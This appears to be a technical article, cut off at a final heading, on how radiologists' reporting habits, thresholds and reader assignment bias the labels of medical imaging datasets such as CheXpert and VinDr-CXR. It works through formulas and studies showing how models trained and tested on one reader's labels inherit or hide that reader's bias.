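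Some disagreement came from the labelling instructions. The largest count, 223 films, was for an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the heart together with the tissues between the lungs), which the five radiologists saw and the report labels lacked. One labelling rule explains at most 65 of these films. The person labelling reports had to leave the item blank whenever the heart was already marked as enlarged, and at most 65 reports had that label. Jain and colleagues think this rule caused the mismatch, but by their own counts it cannot be the main reason. Most of the other reports probably never mentioned the width of the mediastinum.

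### From wording to label

Two radiologists can see the same thing and still produce different labels because they word their reports differently. Suppose each reads 200 films that show a small effusion. One writes "small effusion" for 180 films and "possible small effusion" for 20. The other is more cautious and writes "small effusion" for 120 and "possible small effusion" for 80. If the developer counts uncertain labels as negative, the first radiologist's films yield 180 positive labels and the second's only 120. Counting uncertain labels as positive would give both radiologists 200, but it would also mislabel any clear film on which the cautious radiologist had written "possible small effusion".

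How much uncertain labels matter depends on the finding. Jain and colleagues calculated kappa between report labels and film labels twice, first counting every uncertain label as agreement and then as disagreement. For atelectasis, kappa fell from 0.46 to −0.01, so the measured agreement depends almost entirely on how one counts the uncertain labels. For medical devices, kappa was 0.74 both times.

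Report templates can also bias the labels. A radiologist whose template includes "no pneumothorax" produces an explicit negative for each clear film, while a colleague who mentions only abnormalities leaves a blank. If the developer excludes the blanks, the colleague's films will contribute almost only positives. A template can also produce a false negative if the radiologist forgets to delete "heart size normal" when the heart is enlarged.

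Labeling software can turn a correct and definite sentence into a wrong label. Rafferty and Rajan show a Boston report that ends, "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia," which the CheXpert labeler recorded as positive for pneumonia. Software that sometimes fails to detect a "no" will make more of these errors with a radiologist who rules out pneumonia by name than with one who writes "clear lungs".

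All of these habits can enter CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and the other large public chest X-ray collections that take their labels from reports. One of these, ChestX-ray14, has 112,120 frontal films from the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health. Its labels often reduce uncertain findings to yes or no, according to Rafferty and Rajan, and its reports are not public, so users cannot check whether the radiologist expressed uncertainty. PadChest, a Spanish collection of 160,868 films, is a partial exception, because people labelled 27% of it by hand and a neural network trained on reports labelled the rest.

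### What language models change

A good language model should handle "no focal consolidation" correctly, and can keep degrees of uncertainty that the older rules lose. *Enhancing chest X-ray datasets with privacy-preserving large language models and multi-type annotations* (2024) describes new labels for 227,827 of the Boston reports and for all 112,120 from ChestX-ray14, whose reports the researchers had obtained privately. To check the labels, an image analysis researcher annotated reports by hand under a radiologist's supervision. This tests how accurately the model extracted what was in the reports, but cannot detect anything missing from them.

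Language models could also add their own bias. Jones and colleagues imagine a model trained on more English than Spanish text that labels reports in both languages. Patients at Spanish-speaking hospitals would have worse labels, even if their radiologists were just as good.

Jain and colleagues tried to correct for reporting habits by training a language model to predict, from the text of a report, what radiologists would see on the film. Too few films had labels from radiologists, so they trained it on an image model's output instead, then adjusted its predictions with a regression that used the five radiologists' labels. They scored the result with F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive labels that are correct, and runs from 0 to 1. The average F1 over eight findings was 0.68, compared with 0.54 for the CheXpert labeler.

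Most of that gain was possible without the language model. A simple regression on the old labeler's output reached 0.65, which suggests the omissions are regular enough for a fixed formula to correct some of them. For some findings, the improvement is also smaller than it looks. F1 for an enlarged cardiomediastinum rose from 0.20 to 0.73, but the five radiologists had marked it on 253 of the 500 films, so a program that called every film positive would have scored 0.67. The scores for effusion and oedema hardly changed.

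A program that labels films using only their reports must give two patients with identical reports the same label, even if only one has an enlarged heart. Someone has to look at the films to find out which one. In a project described in Google Research's *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels*, radiologists did this for about 37,000 films from two collections, including ChestX-ray14.

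### Seventeen readers in Hanoi

Labelling from the films themselves avoids the problems of reporting, but not the problem of assignment. VinDr-CXR, a Vietnamese chest X-ray collection, illustrates this because its files record which radiologist, coded R1 to R17, gave each training label. Seventeen radiologists, each with at least eight years of experience, labelled 18,000 films from two hospitals in Hanoi (Nguyen, Lam and colleagues, *VinDr-CXR*, 2022). Three of them read each of the 15,000 training films, without seeing one another's labels or any clinical information, and a panel settled the labels of the 3,000 test films.

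A few readers' habits can dominate a dataset even when it has 17 readers and three opinions on every film. In *Learning from Multiple Expert Annotators for Enhancing Anomaly Detection*, Le, Tran and colleagues (2022) found that the same three radiologists, R8, R9 and R10, annotated 3,315 of 3,516 abnormal training films (94.28%).

The 3,516 films are almost certainly a subset of the 4,394 abnormal training films that Nguyen and colleagues report. Developers often divide their data into five equal parts, train on four and keep the fifth for checking. Dividing 4,394 films as evenly as possible gives four parts of 879 and one of 878, and the four larger parts total exactly 3,516. Le and colleagues don't mention such a split, but the pattern does not depend on it. Hryniewska, Czarnecki and colleagues (2023), in *Prevention is better than cure*, looked at all 15,000 training films and found that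 R8, R9 and R10 had made 95% of the findings.

Chance could not have produced this. Three readers can be chosen from 17 in 680 ways, so if every film had gone to three readers at random, about five of the 3,516 would have gone to R8, R9 and R10 together. Their heavier workload is not enough to explain it either. Each read more than 6,000 films, mostly the same ones. If each read close to 6,000, they read about 40% of the films and should have had about 40% of the abnormal ones.

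Two main explanations remain. The abnormal films may have gone mostly to R8, R9 and R10, or all the readers may have had similar films, with these three using a lower threshold for marking a finding.

The evidence suggests that films were assigned unevenly. Hryniewska and colleagues found that, among readers R1 to R7, R2 made three findings and the other six made none. Nearly all of their films also lacked the patient's age, and gave the sex as "other" or not at all. A reader's threshold cannot change the age recorded in an image file, so these seven must have had films from a different batch. This does not prove that their patients were healthier, because the missing details might only reflect how one hospital exported its files.

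A small recheck gives more direct evidence. A radiologist on Hryniewska and colleagues' team reviewed 170 films labelled "no finding", ten from each of the 17 readers, and judged 32 of the labels wrong.

| Readers | "No finding" films rechecked | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| R1 to R7 | 70 | 9 (13%) |
| R8 to R10 | 30 | 5 (17%) |
| R11 to R17 | 70 | 18 (26%) |

If R8, R9 and R10 each read little more than 6,000 films, up to two-thirds of their films were abnormal. If R1 to R7 had received the same mixture and labelled every film "no finding", the recheck should have found abnormalities on most of their films, but it found them on 13%. Although the recheck relied on small samples and one radiologist's judgement, the gap is too wide for that to matter much. Thresholds may still explain some of the difference between the groups, particularly for R11 to R17, whose "no finding" labels were wrong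 most often.

Nguyen and colleagues count 10,606 of the 15,000 training films as having no finding by majority vote. *Beyond the First Read* (2025) describes the other 4,394 as films on which at least one radiologist marked an abnormality. If both descriptions are exact, two readers never passed a film that the third marked, because such a film would belong to both groups and the totals would exceed 15,000. Three independent readers could hardly have agreed so well. Perhaps someone removed the split decisions afterwards, or sorted the films into clear and abnormal before the readings, which would also explain why the same three people read the abnormal ones.

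This seems to conflict with Nguyen and colleagues' statement that they "randomly shuffled" the images before assigning them. But they may have shuffled the images only within each batch, which would change the order in which a radiologist saw them without mixing the batches.

Differences between R8, R9 and R10 are easier to interpret, because all three read the same films. They agreed on every category for only 46% of the images. Hryniewska and colleagues blame unclear instructions for much of the disagreement. The category "lung opacity" overlaps with six others, and "consolidation" overlaps with "infiltration". The readers also seemed to disagree about whether to mark an enlarged aorta in older patients, in whom it is common. One radiologist may record every finding, while another records only those that are unusual for the patient's age.

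Anyone with the public files can count who read which films, check whether two-to-one splits are absent, and compare R8, R9 and R10 on the films they share. One of these three may have read some of the 201 abnormal films that did not go to all three alongside other radiologists, which would allow a limited comparison of thresholds between the groups. The files don't record who assigned the films or why. A firm answer would require the organisers' assignment records, or a new reading in which all 17 radiologists label the same random sample.

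## What a model learns from one reader's labels

A model that perfectly reproduced one reader's labels would predict that reader's opinion, which may differ from what the patient has.

### What the output tends towards

Take 1,000 chest films that look alike to a model, and suppose 300 of the patients have pneumonia. The model has to give all 1,000 films the same output, because it cannot tell them apart. The usual training penalties are smallest when that output equals the share of the films with a positive label. If p is the true probability of disease for this kind of scan, the output therefore tends towards:

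learned value = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

The first term represents the diseased patients the reader calls positive, and the second represents the reader's false alarms. In *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) proved a general version in which both error rates can vary from image to image.

If 300 of 1,000 films show pneumonia, the true rate is 0.30. A reader with a low threshold might have a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80. That reader labels 285 of the films with pneumonia positive, along with 140 of the 700 without it, so the model learns a rate of 0.425. A reader with a high threshold might have a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.97. That reader labels 210 films with pneumonia and 21 without it positive, so the model learns a rate of 0.231.

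More scans don't correct the error, because they only bring the model's estimate closer to the wrong number. The share of films the first reader labels positive will usually be within about 0.03 of 0.425 with 1,000 films of this kind, and within 0.003 with 100,000.

| True probability of disease | Learned from the low-threshold reader | Learned from the high-threshold reader |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.238 | 0.064 |
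| 0.30 | 0.425 | 0.231 |
| 0.70 | 0.725 | 0.499 |
| 0.95 | 0.913 | 0.667 |

Both columns rise with the true probability, so both models rank patients in the right order. But they flag different sets of patients, because each model has learned its own reader's threshold. If a hospital flags every film that scores above 0.5, the first model flags patients whose true probability of pneumonia is above 0.40, and the second flags only those above 0.70.

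An error of this kind is easy to undo if the reader's accuracy is known:

p = (learned value − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the low-threshold reader, this gives (0.425 − 0.20) / 0.75, or 0.30. But a developer cannot work out the reader's sensitivity and specificity from the labels alone. One who believed this reader's specificity was 0.90 would get 0.38, which is still too high.

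Reader-by-case error does more damage because it can rank patients in the wrong order. Suppose a reader uses the low threshold for films of standing patients and the high one for films of patients lying down. Standing patients with a 30% chance of pneumonia get a score of 0.425, while patients lying down with a 50% chance get 0.365. Moving the cut-off for everyone cannot correct this ranking. Menon and colleagues proved that the ranking stays correct if, roughly, the reader's error rates depend only on how likely the disease is and are highest for the most uncertain images. A reader who treats two equally uncertain films differently because of the patient's position does not meet that condition.

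### Thirteen readers of breast density

Squires, Harkness and colleagues studied the same process with real readers in *The effect of variable labels on deep learning models* (2022). They used breast density scores from 0 to 100% that 13 readers had given in a screening study. For each of two pairs of readers, they took the mammograms both readers had scored and trained a separate model on each reader's scores. Each model's predictions had the same distribution as its reader's scores. The two models in a pair also differed in other ways, but much less than the two readers did, as one would expect if training had averaged out many of the readers' slips.

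Models trained on a single reader's scores were also better at predicting that reader's scores. Their rank correlation with the reader's scores, which measures how well two sets of scores agree on the order of the images, averaged 0.815. A model trained and tested on all readers' scores reached 0.751, although it was trained on far more images. Each single-reader model's predictions were still significantly associated with later breast cancer, so the differences between readers' scales had not removed the ranking needed to estimate risk.

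In these models, however, the readers could influence little except the scale. Squires and colleagues used a fixed network, already trained on everyday photographs, to turn each mammogram into a list of numbers, and fitted only the last step to the density scores. In a second experiment they trained whole networks, one on the average of two readers' scores and another with a separate output for each reader. After they refitted the last step in the same way for both, the two networks' predictions correlated at 0.991, about as closely as those from two training runs of a single design. If the earlier layers are this stable, a developer might be able to correct a density model by refitting its last step on a small set of better labels. But both networks had learned from all the readers, so the experiment does not show what a network would learn from one reader's scores alone.

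### Two raters and two networks

*The Worrisome Impact of an Inter-rater Bias on Neural Network Training* (Shwartzman, Gazit and colleagues, 2019) provided the early demonstration for outlines. The study used 21 brain MRI scans of people with multiple sclerosis from a public competition. Two raters, one with four years' experience of the task and the other with ten, had outlined the lesions on every scan. The average Dice score between their outlines was 0.73.

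Shwartzman and colleagues trained one network on each rater's outlines, using the same design and settings for both. In each round, they used 11 scans for training, five for tuning and five for testing. They repeated the training several times and averaged the outputs so that a network's random starting point would not distort the comparison. Then they scored each network against both raters' outlines.

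| Network trained on | Dice score against the less experienced rater | Dice score against the more experienced rater |
|---|---|---|
| Less experienced rater | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| More experienced rater | 0.72 | 0.82 |

Each network's outlines matched those of the rater it learned from more closely than the two raters' outlines matched each other. They matched the other rater's outlines about as well as the first rater's did. Changing only the rater who supplied the test outlines lowered the score by 0.08 for one network and 0.10 for the other.

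The less experienced rater's outlines also gave a smaller total lesion volume than the colleague's on 15 of the 21 scans, and the network trained on that rater's outlines gave a smaller volume than the other network on 20 of the 21. Doctors use lesion volume to judge how severe the disease is, so a patient could seem to improve only because the hospital had switched from one network to the other.

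Shwartzman and colleagues describe this as an amplification of the raters' bias, but the average gap need not have grown to produce these counts. Suppose one rater's volumes are 10% lower on average, but the gap varies from scan to scan with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points. That rater will have the lower volume on about 71% of scans, or 15 in 21. If training averages out most of the random errors and reduces the standard deviation to 6 points, the network trained on that rater's labels will give the lower volume on 95% of scans, or 20 in 21, even though the average gap is still 10%.

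A larger study of the prostate fits this explanation. In *Label-set impact on deep learning-based prostate segmentation on MRI*, Meglič, Sunoqrot and colleagues (2023) trained one model on each of two sets of expert outlines for the same 198 scans. The median prostate was 9.27% larger in one set than in the other. They tested both models on 233 scans from a Norwegian hospital. Compared with the hospital's own outlines, one model's outlines were 6.66% larger and the other's were 3.73% smaller. The models thus reproduced the systematic difference between the two sets of expert outlines at about its original size.

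In a separate test on 50 of the original scans, the two models agreed with each other better than the two sets of expert outlines did, and their volume differences varied less. Meglič and colleagues conclude that the models had truly learned to outline the prostate and had outperformed the experts whose outlines they were trained on. The models were more consistent, but two models can agree closely while both are wrong, and these two still differed in the same direction as the experts.

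Shwartzman and colleagues also trained a classifier to identify the source of an outline from small blocks of the scan with the outline on top. According to the paper's tables, it attributed 90% of the blocks correctly when the outlines came from the raters and 93% when they came from the two networks (the text gives 87% and 90%). Guessing would be right half the time. Each rater evidently had a recognisable style, and the networks reproduced these styles. The rise from 90% to 93% is weak evidence that the networks exaggerated them, because the results varied by three to five percentage points.

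A second experiment in the same paper used 28 CT scans of bleeding in the brain. One radiologist outlined every haemorrhage twice, once by hand and once by correcting a software tool's suggestions. The hand-drawn volumes were larger on 27 of the 28 scans, and the network trained on them gave larger volumes on all 28. Because the same person produced both sets, this experiment shows the bias of the tool rather than the reader. A dataset can therefore have a systematic error that changing the radiologist would not remove.

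Both collections are small, and the multiple sclerosis project scanned the same patients repeatedly, so its 21 scans amount to fewer than 21 independent tests. Even so, the prostate results show the same pattern with far more patients.

### When errors average out

*Importance of the Quality of Annotation* (LaBella, Kop and colleagues, 2026) tested how much variation in outlines a model can tolerate. A urologist outlined the prostate on 119 MRI scans. The researchers then altered the outlines on the 72 training scans slice by slice, with an equal chance of enlarging, shrinking or keeping each one. They made ten versions of the training set, with alterations of 1 to 10 mm, and trained the same network on each version and on the original. They left the outlines for tuning and testing unaltered.

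| Size of alteration | Average Dice score between altered copies of the same outline | Model's Dice score on 24 test scans |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.917 |
| 3 mm | 0.89 | 0.911 |
| 5 mm | 0.81 | 0.903 |
| 6 mm | 0.78 | 0.884 |
| 7 mm | 0.74 | 0.897 |
| 10 mm | 0.65 | 0.856 |

Alterations of up to 5 mm made no statistically significant difference to performance, while those of 6 mm or more made it significantly worse. The exact boundary is uncertain, because the 7 mm model did better than the 6 mm one, each size had only one training run, and a small loss at 5 mm could easily have gone undetected with 24 test scans. Even so, models trained on heavily altered outlines still did well. At 10 mm, two altered copies of an outline had a Dice score of only 0.65 with each other, yet the model trained on such outlines scored 0.856 against the urologist's originals.

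The experiment's design helps explain why. A point just inside the true edge of the prostate counts as prostate when the outline is unaltered or enlarged, which is two times in three. A point just outside counts as prostate only when the outline is enlarged, which is one time in three. A model that follows the majority will draw the line at the true edge if it has enough slices to learn from.

A reader who always draws the prostate 5 mm too large labels every point in the 5 mm band outside the true outline as prostate, every time. If a slice of the prostate is a circle with a radius of 25 mm, a model that copied this reader perfectly would have a Dice score of about 0.82 against the true outline. LaBella and colleagues suggest that the small contour differences typical between observers do not meaningfully reduce accuracy. Their results support this for differences in both directions, but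 they did not test differences that are always in the same direction.

Vorontsov and Kadoury (2021), in *Label noise in segmentation networks*, compared random and consistent errors in outlines of brain tumours on MRI. Randomly warping the training outlines lowered the Dice score by only 4 to 6%, even when the distortions were unrealistically large. Moving every outline by the same five pixels lowered it by about 10%, and a shift of 30 pixels lowered it by about 53% for three of their four models. The comparison somewhat understates the harm from random error, because they warped each outline afresh every time they used it in training, so the errors could cancel out for a single scan. In a real dataset, a careless outline stays the same throughout training.

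Contrary to the general pattern, one of their results showed that cutting off the left half of every tumour outline, a large and perfectly consistent error, lowered the Dice score by only 5 to 8%. Perhaps the two halves of a tumour look so alike that a network that has learned to mark one tends to mark the other as well. Models do not copy every bias in full, and they may only partly reproduce an error that is hard to predict from the image.

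Random errors can do little harm in classification too. In *Who Said What*, Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) trained a network to recognise handwritten digits after changing half of the training labels to a wrong digit. The error rate on new digits rose only from 1.01% to 2.29%. With 80% of the labels wrong, it was 8.23%. The correct digit was still the most common label for each shape, because the errors were spread over nine other digits. When 80% of the labels for a "3" are wrong, 20% are still "3" and each other digit has about 9%. If the person labelling the digits had called most 3s an 8, the network would have learned to do the same.

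Errors average out only if nothing visible in the image predicts them, the correct label remains the most common one for each kind of scan, and there are enough scans of each kind for that majority to emerge. Occasion error, which varies from one reading to the next, often meets these conditions, but the bias of a reader who labels the whole dataset does not.

Even when a model still learns the most likely label, it does not learn the true probability. If a reader reverses 10% of all labels at random, a patient with a true probability of 0.10 gets a score of 0.18. A screening programme that wants to recall everyone above 0.10 would have to move its cut-off to 0.18, and it would need to know the reader's error rate to do so.

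When scans go at random to many readers, the model learns the average of their labels. If the low-threshold and high-threshold readers each labelled half of the films in the first example, the learned value would be 0.328. This is close to the true 0.30 only because one reader calls too many films positive and the other too few.

### Can a model beat its readers?

Hibi, Zhu and Tyrrell (2023), in *Can Machine Learning Be Better than Biased Readers?*, concluded that machine learning can overcome individual readers' biases. They trained a network on 1,000 chest films of children, half of them with pneumonia, after changing 5 to 25% of the labels. Some versions of the labels had only false positives added, some only false negatives, and some both. To make the network more robust, they penalized it for giving different answers to two randomly flipped copies of the same film.

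AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Over the range of errors, the extra penalty raised the network's AUC from 0.65–0.79 to 0.75–0.84. But a reader who mislabelled 10% of the diseased films and 10% of the healthy ones would have an AUC of 0.90, so the improved network could beat only simulated readers who made considerably more mistakes.

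The experiment is also a poor test of reader bias. Hibi and colleagues chose the films to mislabel at random, so nothing in the image predicted which labels were wrong, whereas real readers tend to err on particular kinds of film. AUC also measures only how the model ranks the films, which a shifted threshold doesn't change. At the highest level of false positives, half of the healthy films were labelled as pneumonia. By the formula, the learned value is then p + 0.5 × (1 − p), which is never below 0.5, so a model could rank every child correctly and still call all of them ill at a cut-off of 0.5.

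They also used correctly labelled films to tune the strength of the penalty, and a developer with only one reader's labels has no such films. Hibi and colleagues say that a bias shared by all the readers would be nearly impossible to correct, because the resulting model would be "accurate but biased". *Learning to Segment from Noisy Annotations* (2023) takes the same view of outlines, and its method for removing bias needs a small set of carefully checked outlines as a reference.

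Another option is to mix readers. Shwartzman and colleagues kept all of the less experienced reader's training outlines and added some or all of the other reader's.

| Training outlines | Dice score against the less experienced rater | Dice score against the more experienced rater |
|---|---|---|
| Less experienced rater only (11 scans) | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| With 4 scans from the more experienced rater | 0.78 | 0.77 |
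| With 5 scans | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| With all 11 scans | 0.80 | 0.79 |

Four scans from the more experienced rater were enough to close 0.03 of the 0.08 gap between that rater and a network trained only on the colleague's outlines. This could be useful when an expert has little time. However, the network trained on both raters agreed less well with each of them than a network trained on that rater alone. The scores cannot show whether this compromise was closer to the true lesions, because the raters' outlines were the only standard.

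A model can therefore outperform its readers by being more consistent than they are. It can be less biased than they are only if it has information from outside their labels, or if the readers' biases happen to point in opposite directions.

### Bias confined to one group of patients

Sometimes a reader's error affects only one group of patients, or a hospital's only reader affects only that hospital's patients. What the model does with such an error depends on whether it can recognise the group from the image. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, showed that for two groups, A and B, the learned value is a weighted average:

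learned value = P(A given the image) × value learned in A + P(B given the image) × value learned in B

Suppose 20% of the patients with an obvious pneumonia belong to group B and the rest to group A, and the reader misses 30% of the pneumonias in B but none in A. If the model can tell the group from the image, it learns to assign these pneumonias a probability of 0.70 in B and 1.00 in A. If it cannot, it learns to assign 0.94 to all of them. The second model treats the groups alike, and at a cut-off of 0.5 it would flag all of these pneumonias, including those the reader missed.

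Jones and colleagues tested how biased labels affect a network by relabelling 25% of the diseased patients in one group as healthy, in eleven combinations of dataset and patient characteristic. A network could barely tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina (AUC 0.64), but could tell it almost perfectly from a chest X-ray (AUC up to 0.99). Where the AUC for recognising the group was below 0.9, the wrong labels did no significant harm. The further the AUC rose above 0.9, the more accuracy the network lost on the mislabelled group, while its accuracy on the other group was mostly unaffected. All of the chest X-ray combinations were above 0.9, whether the groups were defined by age, sex or race, so in chest radiography a labelling bias against one group is likely to reduce accuracy mainly for that group.

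Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, also varied the size of the group. They trained networks to classify about 192,000 mammograms as dense or not dense, and grouped the images by scanner manufacturer, which a network could identify perfectly. In one group at a time, they relabelled 30% of the patients in the second-highest density category as not dense. For comparison, they did the same in a random third of the images, which a network could not distinguish from the rest. This comparison resembles a dataset divided at random among three readers, one of whom has a higher threshold for "dense".

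A network's output needs a cut-off before it can sort images into two classes. Stanley and colleagues chose the cut-off that classified 10% of the non-dense images in a separate tuning set as dense. They identified the non-dense images using either the correct labels or labels with the same bias as the training set. The table gives the sensitivity for dense breasts in the affected group.

| Group with altered labels | Share of images | Unaltered training labels | Altered training labels, cut-off from correct labels | Altered training labels, cut-off from altered labels |
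|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujifilm | 2.7% | 0.923 | 0.750 | 0.728 |
| GE | 8.3% | 0.914 | 0.780 | 0.726 |
| Hologic | 89.0% | 0.915 | 0.898 | 0.518 |
| Random third | 33.3% | 0.916 | 0.910 | 0.826 |

Correct labels in the tuning set did not help the two small groups much. The network had learned to give their dense images lower scores, and the cut-off depended mostly on the large group, whose scores were still normal. A hospital that contributes 3% of a dataset and has its own radiologist could be in the same position. Its patients would get worse results even if the developer chose the cut-off carefully.

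When the altered labels were in the Hologic group, correct tuning labels repaired nearly all of the damage, because the scores had shifted for most of the dataset and the cut-off shifted with them. With altered tuning labels, sensitivity fell to 0.518, lower than that of the altered labels themselves, which still marked about 73% of the dense Hologic images as dense.

The reason is how the cut-off was set. After the relabelling, about a fifth of the Hologic images labelled non-dense actually showed dense breasts. The network gives these images high scores, so they use up the 10% allowance for false positives. To stay within that allowance, the cut-off has to rise until more than half of the relabelled images fall below it, along with many correctly labelled dense images that look just like them. A developer who takes both the training labels and the cut-off from one reader can therefore get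 a model that misses more than the reader does.

When the altered labels were in a random third and the cut-off was set using altered labels, sensitivity fell to about 0.83 in all three thirds, including the two with correct labels. Random assignment did not prevent the loss caused by the high-threshold reader, but spread it evenly across the groups. These errors were artificial and were added to labels that Stanley and colleagues assumed were correct. Groups of patients may also behave differently from groups of scanners.

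Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* that the harm from biased outlines can grow suddenly. They used images of faces, cells and skin lesions, not scans, but the faces allowed a well-controlled test. They shrank the outlines of some of the women's faces and none of the men's, then compared the models' accuracy for the two groups using intersection over union, a measure of overlap similar to the Dice score. The true gap between men and women was 5.5 percentage points with half of the women's outlines shrunk and 17.0 with three-quarters shrunk, although it appeared to narrow when they scored the models against the altered outlines. A jump of this kind would occur if the models learned the majority label, because somewhere above one half the shrunken edge becomes the usual label for a woman's face.

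When all of the women's outlines were shrunk, two standard methods for random label errors left gaps of 21.1 and 21.3 points, compared with 21.0 for ordinary training. Parikh and colleagues instead gave the network each image's group during training and ignored the edges of the women's outlines, then had it outline every face in the style it had learned from the men's. This reduced the gap to 9.0 points, and to 0.5 when only half of the women's outlines were shrunk. The method requires one group with sound labels, which a dataset labelled entirely by one reader may not have.

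## Why test results can hide reader bias

Developers usually train a model on part of a dataset and test it on the rest. If one radiologist labelled the whole dataset, that radiologist's bias is in the test labels too. Suppose the radiologist habitually calls fluid an infection and the model has learned to do the same. Whenever both make this error on a test scan, the model's answer is marked correct.

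Errors in the test labels can also make a good model look worse than it is. If the reference standard is wrong about a scan for reasons unrelated to the model's own errors, the model will often be right but scored as wrong. The size of either effect depends on how often the model and the reference standard are wrong about the same scans.

### A better model with a lower score

Suppose a reader with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% labels 10,000 scans, of which 1,000 show disease. The reader labels 900 of the diseased scans and 450 of the 9,000 healthy ones positive, for a total of 1,350. A model with a sensitivity and specificity of 95%, whose errors are independent of the reader's, calls 855 of those 900 diseased scans and about 22 of those 450 healthy ones positive. Measured against the reader's labels, the model appears to find about 877 of 1,350 cases, a sensitivity of 65%.

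Most of the model's apparent misses are healthy patients whom the reader wrongly labelled positive. The model correctly classifies about 428 of these patients as negative, but each one counts as a missed case because the test treats the reader's labels as correct. Only 45 of the apparent misses are patients who have the disease.

If p is the prevalence, the share of scans that show disease, the general formula for unrelated errors is:

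measured sensitivity = [p × Sm × Sr + (1 − p) × (1 − Cm) × (1 − Cr)] / [p × Sr + (1 − p) × (1 − Cr)]

If a model's errors are related to the reader's, the sensitivity and specificity measured against that reader's labels can be very different from what they would be if the errors were unrelated.

| Model | True sensitivity | True specificity | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
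| Never wrong on the same scan as the reader | 95% | 95% | 63% | 94% |
| Errors unrelated to the reader's | 95% | 95% | 65% | 94% |
| Errors overlap the reader's as much as possible | 95% | 95% | 100% | 99% |
| Exact copy of the reader | 90% | 95% | 100% | 100% |

The model that exactly copies the radiologist's labels misses 100 diseased patients, while the model whose errors are unrelated to the radiologist's misses 50. But the copy gets a perfect score when tested against those labels, so a developer using them to choose between the two models would pick the worse one.

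A developer who knew the reader's accuracy could calculate the model's true figures from the measured ones, but only if the model's errors were unrelated to the reader's. For the model that copies the reader exactly, that calculation gives an impossible sensitivity of 151%. If the errors overlapped less, the result would still be too high but could look plausible and go unnoticed.

Real models usually fall between these extremes. They can learn much of a reader's bias, but they cannot predict the errors that vary from one reading to the next, so those errors in the test labels lower their scores. If many readers each labelled a random share of the scans, their individual biases also act largely like random errors in the test labels. The model may then look worse than it is, although any error that all the readers share still counts as correct.

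### Why rare findings suffer most

Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated tests that use labels a language model has extracted from radiology reports. They created 10,000 artificial cases at each of several prevalences and varied the labels' sensitivity and specificity between 90% and 100%. At 10% prevalence, a model that never made a mistake had a measured sensitivity of only about 53% when the labels had a specificity of 90%, even if they missed no disease. The 1,000 real cases were mixed with 900 false ones. (The abstract gives the 53% for a label specificity of 95%, but the formula gives 69% there.)

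When most patients have the disease, the problem moves to specificity. At 90% prevalence, labels that missed a tenth of the disease reduced the perfect model's measured specificity to about 53%. Applying the same formulas to the earlier reader and the model with unrelated errors gives:

| Prevalence | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19% | 95% |
| 10% | 65% | 94% |
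| 30% | 85% | 91% |
| 70% | 93% | 77% |
| 90% | 94% | 51% |

The model's true sensitivity and specificity are 95% in every row. If two hospitals with equally good readers tested the model, and prevalence was 10% at the first and 30% at the second, it would seem to work much better at the second.

Chavoshi and colleagues also calculated the best possible score if the model's errors overlapped with the labels' errors as favourably as possible. For a model with a true sensitivity of 95%, even this score was below 95% when the labels' specificity was below 95% at 10% prevalence, or below 93% at 30% prevalence. They recommend that anyone extracting labels for a rare finding concentrate on avoiding false positives. Their random trials assumed that the model's errors were unrelated to the labels' errors, which explains why the scores were so consistently too low. The score of a model trained on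 similar labels might fall much less.

### Chest films scored against two kinds of label

A model's scores can also differ between label sources because the sources record different things, as radiology reports and films do. Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, using 650 chest films from Cambridge University Hospitals. Two consultant radiologists labelled the films without seeing the reports or the patients' histories, and a senior radiologist settled their disagreements. The same two consultants separately labelled the reports without seeing the films. Fytas and colleagues scored a wide range of models against each set of labels and ranked them by AUC.

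The table compares the final film labels with the labels from the reports.

| Finding | Kappa between film and report labels | Correlation between model rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 0.54–0.56 | about 0.96 |
| Lung opacity | 0.40–0.43 | 0.80–0.81 |
| Consolidation | 0.22–0.24 | 0.88–0.89 |
| Atelectasis | 0.23–0.25 | 0.80–0.87 |

These correlations are fairly high, but they include many weak models that do badly on any labels. The rankings changed more near the top, where a hospital would choose. The best model for consolidation by the film labels ranked 13th by the report labels, and the best model for atelectasis by the report labels ranked ninth by the film labels. Among models that had learned from images and report text together and then had further training on Cambridge films, the two atelectasis rankings had a correlation of only 0.21. Several of the strongest models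 were in this group. Their scores were close together, so a drop of several places may reflect only a small difference in AUC.

The scores moved less than the rankings. The models' average AUC for lung opacity was 0.77 against the film labels and 0.73 to 0.74 against the report labels. For consolidation, it was 0.77 and 0.71. The models scored higher against the film labels even though most had trained on report labels, so sharing a label source with the test does not guarantee a higher score. Fytas and colleagues suggest that film labels are easier to match because a model, like the person labelling from film, has only the film to go on.

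The film labels for atelectasis may also reflect one person's opinion. One consultant marked 44 films positive and the other marked 165. The final labels have the same totals as the second consultant's: 165 positive, 37 uncertain and 448 negative. A small network that predicted the final labels from the two consultants' labels reached a kappa of 1.00, which it could have achieved by copying the second consultant every time. The senior radiologist appears to have sided with that consultant throughout. If so, the atelectasis ranking depends on the threshold of a reader who called almost four times as many films positive as a colleague did.

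Even a single report can give conflicting labels. Fytas and colleagues had the findings and impression sections of 735 Boston reports labelled separately. Agreement between the two sets of labels was low, with a kappa of 0.33 for effusion and 0.20 for atelectasis. The model rankings again depended on which section supplied the labels.

### Fifty knees and two sets of grades

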